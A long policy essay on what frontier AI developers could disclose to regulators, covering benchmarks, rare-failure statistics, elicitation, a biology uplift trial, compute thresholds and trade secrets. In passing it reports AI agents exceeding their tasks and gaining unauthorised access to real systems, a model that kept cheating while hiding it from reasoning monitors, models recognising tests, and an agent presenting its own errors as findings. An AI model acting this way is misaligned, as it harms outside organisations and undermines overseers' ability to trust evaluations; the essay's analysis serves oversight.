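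- which tools the model had, and how much time and computing power it could use;
- what the test consisted of, and who marked it;
- how many times the developer ran the test, and how much the results varied.

Any of these can change what a score means. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives both scores and times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra looks only slightly better if you compare the scores alone, but it also worked almost twice as fast.

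Averages across tests can also hide differences. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A regulator worried about hacking would probably care more about the software score.

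Some of the tests are also poor. Epoch reviews benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one batch, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on four others.

Medicines and aircraft have standard formats for stating what a product can do and under what conditions. A drug label gives the dose and the kind of patient the drug is for, and a flight manual gives the length of runway an aircraft needs at a particular weight, altitude and temperature. AI has no equally standard format, so a regulator would have to specify one.

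### The developer may not know

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one use out of every 10,000, at random. If p is the probability of the behaviour in a single test, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, that chance is about 10%. A developer that ran 1,000 tests would probably not see the behaviour and might report that the model was safe. It would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. If customers used the model 10 million times a day, the behaviour would happen about 1,000 times a day.

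If a model does not show a behaviour in n tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that the behaviour's true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without the behaviour, the developer can therefore claim only that it occurs less than about once in 330 uses. A regulator should ask for that figure and the number of tests, rather than accept "none" as a result.

Drug trials can also miss rare reactions. If a company gives a drug to 3,000 patients, there is only about a 26% chance that any of them will have a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. This is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval. Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which no manufacturer can demonstrate by flying. Engineers instead test individual parts and calculate how likely they are to fail together. AI developers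 can't do the same calculation, because nobody knows how to divide a model into parts with known failure rates.

AI developers can at least run many tests at once. If each of 30,000 tests took 40 minutes, 1,000 copies of a model would finish them in 20 hours. But a person or another AI system would then have to decide which runs had gone wrong.

The arithmetic also depends on the tests resembling real use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that they often don't, because developers' testers are mostly adults with technical jobs who look for failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look to a child like ordinary conversation. Some harms, such as dependence on an AI companion, build up over months and can't appear in a short test before release.

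Tests will not reveal a capability that nobody thought to test for. A regulator can at least ask which dangers the developer did not test for, whether staff have noticed anything surprising outside the formal tests, and for updates after release. Even a strong regulator may not get these updates automatically. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after deployment.

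### Scores depend on effort

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and extra training. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Someone who saw only the standard results would think Fable 5.2 was clearly the better reasoner.

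Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in an adapted setup that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. If products such as ChatGPT normally do this, the adapted setup may be closer to how people use the model. MindStudio, a software company, objects to OpenAI comparing the result with those of older models that it had tested under less favourable conditions.

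OpenAI wanted a high score on a reasoning test, so it had a reason to look for the best setup. On a test of hacking or biology, a high score may oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has less reason to do the same. It can run the standard setup, record 70% and look no further, without telling the regulator anything false.

Testers can also understate a model's ability by accident. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment on other models that Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run. Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human tester who made the same mistake in a weapons evaluation could wrongly conclude that a model was harmless.

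People may also find better ways to elicit a model's capabilities after its developer has made a disclosure. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The Center had tested newer models and given them better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The two figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

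Customers can often improve the scaffolding around a model too, so a report that was accurate in June may understate what the same model can do by December. Medicines don't have this problem, because they don't get stronger after leaving the factory. Aircraft owners can modify their aircraft, but they need approval for major changes.

A regulator can ask for the highest score the developer obtained, a description of every setup it tried, and the staff time and computing power it spent. Failed attempts are useful because they show how hard the developer looked for the model's capabilities, but public results tend to leave them out. Dave and colleagues made the same assumption in their simulation, where a company's published score could only go up. The regulator can also require the developer to try as hard on dangerous tasks as it does on the tests it advertises.

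By running its own tests, the regulator could better check whether the developer had stopped too early. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with developers' agreement, but such tests carry risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. For several weeks, then, one of the most experienced government testers could not fully examine what models could do in a cyberattack.

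### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Even a thorough test of a model may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Frontier models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, but a beginner doing the lab work also needs skills that are hard to learn from text.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that developers normally add.

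For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory without guidance. Together, their tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one that researchers commonly use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

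Other results were more favourable to AI. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62 times.

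The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few succeeded that the researchers later calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models are also old now, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

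The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that an expert might have noticed but a beginner would not. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

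A developer that had run this trial could truthfully tell a regulator either that AI made "no significant difference" or that it made success 1.4 times as likely. The regulator would need the number of successes in each group and the full uncertainty range, because the data are compatible both with AI being no help and with it more than doubling a beginner's chances.

### Unreliable workers can still be dangerous

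Benchmarks can be a poor guide to office work as well. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and none met the standards it applies to its staff, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong of Epoch, 2026; not the Hong who led the laboratory trial). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index.

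Writing about an earlier round, Epoch's researchers gave several reasons for the gap. Benchmark tasks tend to be easy to mark, and companies sometimes train their models for them. Models also did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. Epoch counts 65% as a failure, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Its tasks come from a single research organisation, so the scores may not apply to other workplaces. But they show that two models with almost the same benchmark results can differ a lot in practice.

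A regulator can't assume that benchmarks exaggerate the danger, though. A model that usually fails is of little use to an employer but may still be useful to a criminal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network each time it tries. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who could make 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same 5% would be less alarming for laboratory work, where each failed attempt uses up days and materials. A regulator should therefore ask for the success rate over many attempts as well as one, and for the time and money each attempt takes.

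Drug regulators also rely on imperfect substitutes for health outcomes, as the FDA did when it approved Aduhelm because it cleared amyloid. But they can wait for a larger trial of the same drug. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. A regulator could ask developers to pay for such trials regularly, but the results would usually be about models from the previous year.

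### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere.

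An AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use, and its developer may not know. Pills and aircraft parts don't pose this problem because they don't detect tests, but Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI regulator can similarly ask for evidence from monitored real use alongside the test results, and for a record of how often the model appeared to identify a task as a test.

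### Models at work before release

A report tied to a model's release comes too late for risks that arise while the developer uses the model internally, for instance to develop more AI. One of the two OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased.

California's law, like the one in Illinois, requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's submission page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law, *CA SB53*, also requires each developer's published safety framework to cover how the developer assesses and manages these risks.

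This schedule suits AI better than a deadline tied to release, because officials can learn about a model that the company never sells. But the law does not specify which tests an assessment must include, so two companies could send California summaries that officials could not compare. A California State Assembly committee analysis found that the bill also set no particular standards for public disclosures. Developers only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

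A developer can also delay reporting bad news. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A developer that got an alarming result in the first week of a quarter could withhold it until the next summary, provided no reportable incident had occurred. By then the company might already have replaced the model, as Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within months.

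A regulator could ask for a standard list of every model in internal use that outperforms the company's best public one. For each, the developer would state:

- when staff began using it;
- which tools and internal systems it can reach;
- which tests it has had and with what results;
- which tests are still to come.

The regulator could also require developers to promptly report any result above an agreed level. It would still need a way to check what they report, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

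The FDA learns about a new compound before the first volunteer takes it, and an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype. But a frontier AI developer's first risky use of a new model may be routine work inside the company, which in most cases does not require anyone's permission.

### Details that would help an attacker

A precise account of a dangerous capability may help someone misuse it. A full list of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found would have helped officials judge the danger, but it would also have given attackers targets until companies repaired the flaws. A description of which requests get past a model's safeguards has the same drawback.

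The risk that disclosure will help people misuse a product is mostly absent in medicines and aviation. If a drug maker explains why its painkiller causes heart attacks, other companies can avoid the same mistake, and hardly anyone can misuse the information. Accident investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes for the same reason. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because American regulators limit who may read plants' security plans and punish leaks.

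Some detail can be published safely. Before Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. The paper includes the success rates and their uncertainty, so readers can judge the evidence. The board included a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial. The Forum is an industry group whose members include the three companies whose models the trial used. It had no authority over the trial's design. But if a developer helps decide what is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't easily tell whether it withheld information because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

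Confidential disclosure to a regulator reduces this problem if the regulator can keep secrets. Kolt and colleagues suggest that dedicated agencies might each receive the information in their field, with details of hacking abilities going to cybersecurity officials and biological details to biosecurity officials. They also propose that developers supply the code and data behind their safety evaluations. This would let officials check the results, but it would also make the files more valuable to steal.

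A state emergency agency may not want to store such material. It could take a written report with the scores, ranges and test conditions, and send qualified staff to read the dangerous details at the developer's offices. Illinois already lets developers insist on on-site reading for auditors, who are not allowed to take notes. Officials under the same restriction would have to compare different companies' results from memory.

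## Why training practices are hard to disclose

If tests can't reveal everything about a model, a regulator might also ask how the developer made it, much as the FDA inspects drug factories as well as reviewing trial results. Developers can answer this more easily than questions about capabilities, because they keep records of their training runs. But they are much less willing to answer it, because a competitor could use those records to improve its own models.

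### Four kinds of secret

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Information about this training falls into four groups.

| Practice | What a regulator could learn | What a competitor could learn |
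|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether the developer removed dangerous material, such as methods for making viruses, and whether test questions leaked into the training text | Which sources are worth collecting or buying, and in what proportions |
| Computation | Whether a legal threshold applies, and how big a step the model is from the last one | How efficiently the developer trains |
| Methods | What behaviour the developer rewarded, including by accident | Techniques that took years of failed experiments to find |
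| Use of AI to develop AI | How soon a much stronger model might arrive, and how much of the work people still check | Which research tasks are worth automating |

A regulator often needs to know only one fact about a training method. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on a coding task. The model often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. A regulator that relies on a company's monitoring of its models' reasoning would therefore want to know whether the company had trained any of them in this way. The company could answer in a sentence, without revealing much about its training methods.

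Other facts can help competitors work out what a developer has not disclosed. The number of operations in pretraining is roughly six times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses to process each token. Suppose a developer disclosed that pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A competitor might guess from the model's speed and price that it uses 500 billion parameters for each token. It could then estimate that the developer trained the model on about 30 trillion tokens.

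### What Europe and California ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give three audiences different amounts of information about training. The AI Office can ask for the most detailed version, the developer's technical documentation. This has to cover where theLLM's training data came from and how the developer filtered them, how much computation and time training took, and the training methods, including the reasons for the main design choices. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter version. The public gets a summary of the training content, which follows a template that the European Commission published in July 2025.

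The training-data summary that the EU requires is deliberately vague. A large developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. But it only has to report the total amount of text as one of three ranges. The highest starts at 10 trillion tokens, so most frontier models probably fall into it. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

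California's AB 2013 requires disclosure only about training data, and only to the public. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post documentation about their training data on their websites (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, in *Trade Secrets 2026*). The documentation must include the sources of the data, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). The law has no compute threshold, so it also applies to small developers. It gives officials no right to see anything beyond the published summary.

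A reader would learn little about catastrophic risk from either of these public summaries. A developer could describe its sources accurately without revealing whether it had filtered out advanced virology. The EU's technical documentation could show whether the developer had done so, but only if the AI Office asks for that documentation.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect. It argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague to follow. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, the company called AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint and said the datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block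 Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's claim that the law gives competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continued. He criticised xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). To win its property argument, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found its case too abstract. A company in this position has to explain its secrets to a court to protect them, though courts can usually accept such evidence under seal.

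The judge who declined to block California's training data disclosure law still found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). To block the law, xAI needed to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 22 July 2026, two groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting California. One came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, whose *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) 28 scholars and civil society groups joined. The other came from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments. It argued that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, according to Knight Institute's *Public needs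 greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*. AB 2013 stays in force during the appeal unless a court orders otherwise.

The Ninth Circuit has ruled against a disclosure law before. X Corp., the social media company that xAI later acquired, challenged a California law that made large platforms report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the court held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the reporting requirements and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal costs.

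A list of data sources is more like an ingredients label than an opinion about hate speech, so AB 2013 may well survive a constitutional challenge. Laws that require a company to judge its own product are at greater risk. A few weeks before the X Corp. ruling, the same court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though businesses would have given those assessments to the state in confidence. Confidentiality alone therefore does not remove the constitutional problem. A duty to report how many operations a training run used would be easier to defend than a duty to explain why its risks are acceptable, although a regulator might learn more from the explanation.

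The property argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it published information it had promised to keep secret. The Court also held that a company could not complain if it had known the terms when it handed the information over.

### Why computation is a weakening guide

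Lawmakers chose computation as a threshold because it is easy to count and once tracked capability well. When California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2025, it seemed likely to cover the models that mattered most. Performing that many operations would take 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a little over three months at 40% of their top speed.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models but now thinks most of them used fewer than 10²⁶. He adds that Anthropic's statement does not rule out a higher figure for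 its largest models, Mythos and Fable.

Anthropic clarified that its compute figure includes post-training, according to backslashN, so counting fine-tuning doesn't change whether California's law covers its models. The law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company used 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, its model would be just under the threshold, and another round of reinforcement learning of the same size would take it over. A figure for pretraining alone would therefore not have settled whether the law covered Anthropic's models.

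The effect on coverage depends on the duty. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. If Anthropic has done so, as seems likely, it must publish a safety framework. But developers must publish transparency reports on release and report critical safety incidents only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to do either for most of its 2026 releases. California's law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The thresholds in New York and Illinois are materially the same. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a rival that kept all its models just under 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under these laws, however capable the models were.

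Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended since June that the threshold be lowered to 10²⁵ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That would match the EU's threshold. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, but he acknowledged that it cannot see their figures.

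A lower threshold would help for a while. Nesov, replying to backslashN, estimates that methods introduced in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third. If that happened every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset roughly two years of these gains. It would also cover more companies as training became cheaper, including some far behind the frontier. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of business users. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

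A frontier developer would find it harder to shrink its total spending than the size of a single training run. It can train a powerful model in a modest final run after spending far more on experiments. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A law could therefore apply to any company whose research computing exceeded a set amount, and then cover all its most capable models. Accountants also already check a company's total spending, but not the size of a single run.

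### What one series of numbers revealed

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text before post-training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

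Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought it was more urgent for the industry to agree on shared safety measures, and he proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on their progress.

The series had only 13 models, and OpenAI measured them all on text from its own code. Within two days, METR found a sharp change in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

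Mowshowitz noticed in the same figures that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. His *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concluded that, apart from one larger model, nearly all of the company's progress in that period had come from post-training and reasoning. The chart also showed that OpenAI had an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2. A competitor would want to know both things, and so would a regulator trying to judge what was coming.

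The figures don't show why the loss started falling faster. One possibility is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the faster fall might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small. A regulator could settle much of this by asking OpenAI for information that outsiders lack: the training dates, the computation used for each model and the results on other text.

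Loss also doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A law that limited only loss would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

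Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return. The exchange suggests that companies will sometimes disclose a secret if their competitors do the same. A legal duty that applied to all companies at once would make disclosure easier, since none would have to go first.

### AI that helps to build AI

A developer's use of AI in its own research may be the most important practice to disclose, because it could make every other disclosure go out of date faster. None of the American state laws specifically requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does.

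Anthropic has volunteered some figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model increased their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

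In September, Anthropic proposed better measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In one week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety work, so another company could produce a very different figure for the same activities.

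METR had much closer access to the underlying evidence when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR had secured the right to tell readers when its findings depended on something it had to leave out, but readers still had to take the conclusions largely on trust.

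METR's chart left some models unnamed but still gave a clue about their training. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that some of these models had the same dates as public ones, and infers that the matching models were versions of the same pretrained model. A confidential report to a regulator could have included the names without giving competitors this clue.

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that this would give Washington a closer look at AI's role, while President Trump's task force is still working out the government's relationship with developers.

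A duty to disclose how much AI research is automated would need standard definitions, or each company would pick the measure that suited it. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much control people have. An official would learn more from a list of the decisions that AI agents can make without a person's approval, such as starting a large training run or changing the code that monitors other agents. That list would be of little use to competitors, unlike a description of how the agents divide up their research, which could help them a lot.

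### How other regulators keep secrets

When a drug company must disclose a secret belonging to its supplier, the supplier can give it directly to the regulator. A firm that makes an active ingredient by a confidential process and sells it to several drug makers can describe the process to the FDA in a drug master file. When a customer applies to sell a medicine, the supplier authorises the FDA to consult the file, which the customer never sees. If reviewers find a fault, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only that the file has a problem.

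The same arrangement could suit AI. Bank examiners already ask banks about the AI systems they buy, but the banks don't know how the developers trained those systems. A developer could file one description with the regulators, who would consult it when they examined any bank that used the model. But the FDA does not approve master files, and it reads one only when a customer's application depends on it. A similar system for AI would therefore not help with a model that the developer kept for internal use.

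Banks have stronger protection. Examination findings legally belong to the regulator, even when the bank has a copy, and the bank generally can't show them to outsiders without permission. Federal public-records law exempts examination reports from disclosure. Under a law that covers federal agencies generally, an official who leaks a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year.

Banks can also show examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. Normally, an American company that gives a privileged document to one government agency can no longer withhold it from people who sue the company, a rule the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2012. Congress exempted banks in 2006 for documents they share with their supervisors. AI developers have no such exemption. If OpenAI gave California a lawyer's frank analysis of the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face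 might be able to demand it in a lawsuit, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise it to send a less candid document.

California's SB 53 exempts companies' submissions and employees' reports from public-records requests. Journalists and competitors therefore can't use such requests to obtain these documents, but a judge can still order a company to produce its own copies. SB 53 gives training records no special protection because developers don't have to submit them. If California began requiring them, the legislature would need to extend the exemption at the same time.

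### A demand for code and a stolen inbox

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed that firms using automated trading keep their source code ready for inspection. Officials could have read it without a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court. Traders objected that the code was their most valuable property and that the government could not keep it safe. Hackers had just stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people from another federal agency.

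In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its commissioners would have had to authorise each request for code. The compromise still didn't require a subpoena, and the industry kept opposing the plan. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and replaced it with general principles that gave the agency no access to code.

AI developers would probably resist a demand for their training code just as hard as trading firms did, though the code would reveal much less about how the product behaves. An official can read the instructions that a trading program follows, but most of what a language model does comes from its training. A regulator might do better to ask for a written account of the training and the right to inspect the underlying records on the company's premises.

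A breach at the OCC, a US bank regulator, later showed that the traders had reason to worry. In February 2025 the OCC discovered that hackers had been reading its officials' email. The hackers had been in the email system since 2023 and, according to Bloomberg, had access to about 150,000 messages from around 100 accounts. The OCC told Congress that some of the messages contained highly sensitive information about the condition of banks.

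Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sending the OCC less information electronically. The banks could not refuse to be examined, so the OCC could still send people to read the documents on site. An AI developer that shares information voluntarily could stop sharing it. Its secrets might also attract more capable thieves, since a foreign government that could not steal a model might try to steal a description of how to train one instead.

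The breach is a good reason to keep fewer copies. A regulator rarely needs to store the full recipe to check a claim about it, so on-site reading could work for training records as well as for dangerous test results.

### Sharing between authorities

Three states will soon receive reports on the same few companies, and their officials will want to compare the reports. California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It is unclear whether those include agencies in other states. The provision does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use, which may be the most informative documents California receives.

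*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York, whose AI office will be part of the state's financial regulator, share confidential AI safety reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without an AI law, or without the staff to run their own scheme, could then see the information New York has.

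Illinois' deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's, so if the states shared reports, California could learn of an incident more than a week before the company had to report it there. Both states could also check whether the company had given them the same account.

The main difficulty in sharing reports between states is that each state has its own laws. A report that New York can withhold from the public might be open to a records request in another state. Each new recipient is also another possible target for hackers. The states would need to agree in advance on who may read a report, where they may store it and what they will do if someone demands it.

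US and European drug regulators took years to solve a similar problem. The FDA used to remove trade secrets from its factory inspection reports before giving them to European officials. In August 2017, the two sides signed a commitment that let the FDA share the complete reports, which helped each side rely on the other's inspections instead of repeating them. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but the United States has no federal AI regulator with comparable files to offer in return.

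## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

People who want frontier developers to report to regulators often point to medicines, aviation and banking. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers know things about safety that governments don't.
2. Compulsory disclosure helped regulators to reduce harm in other industries.
3. AI resembles those industries in the respects that made disclosure work.
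4. The costs are acceptable.

### What developers know

A UN scientific panel found that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised activity in May 2026 by the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July (recounted in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). If a regulator had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents were under control, the company might have given an honest but incorrect answer.

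After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests, which no outsider could have done. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later found a fourth. A developer can therefore hold evidence of an incident that nobody at the company has recognised, so a duty to disclose is much less useful without a duty to keep records and check them.

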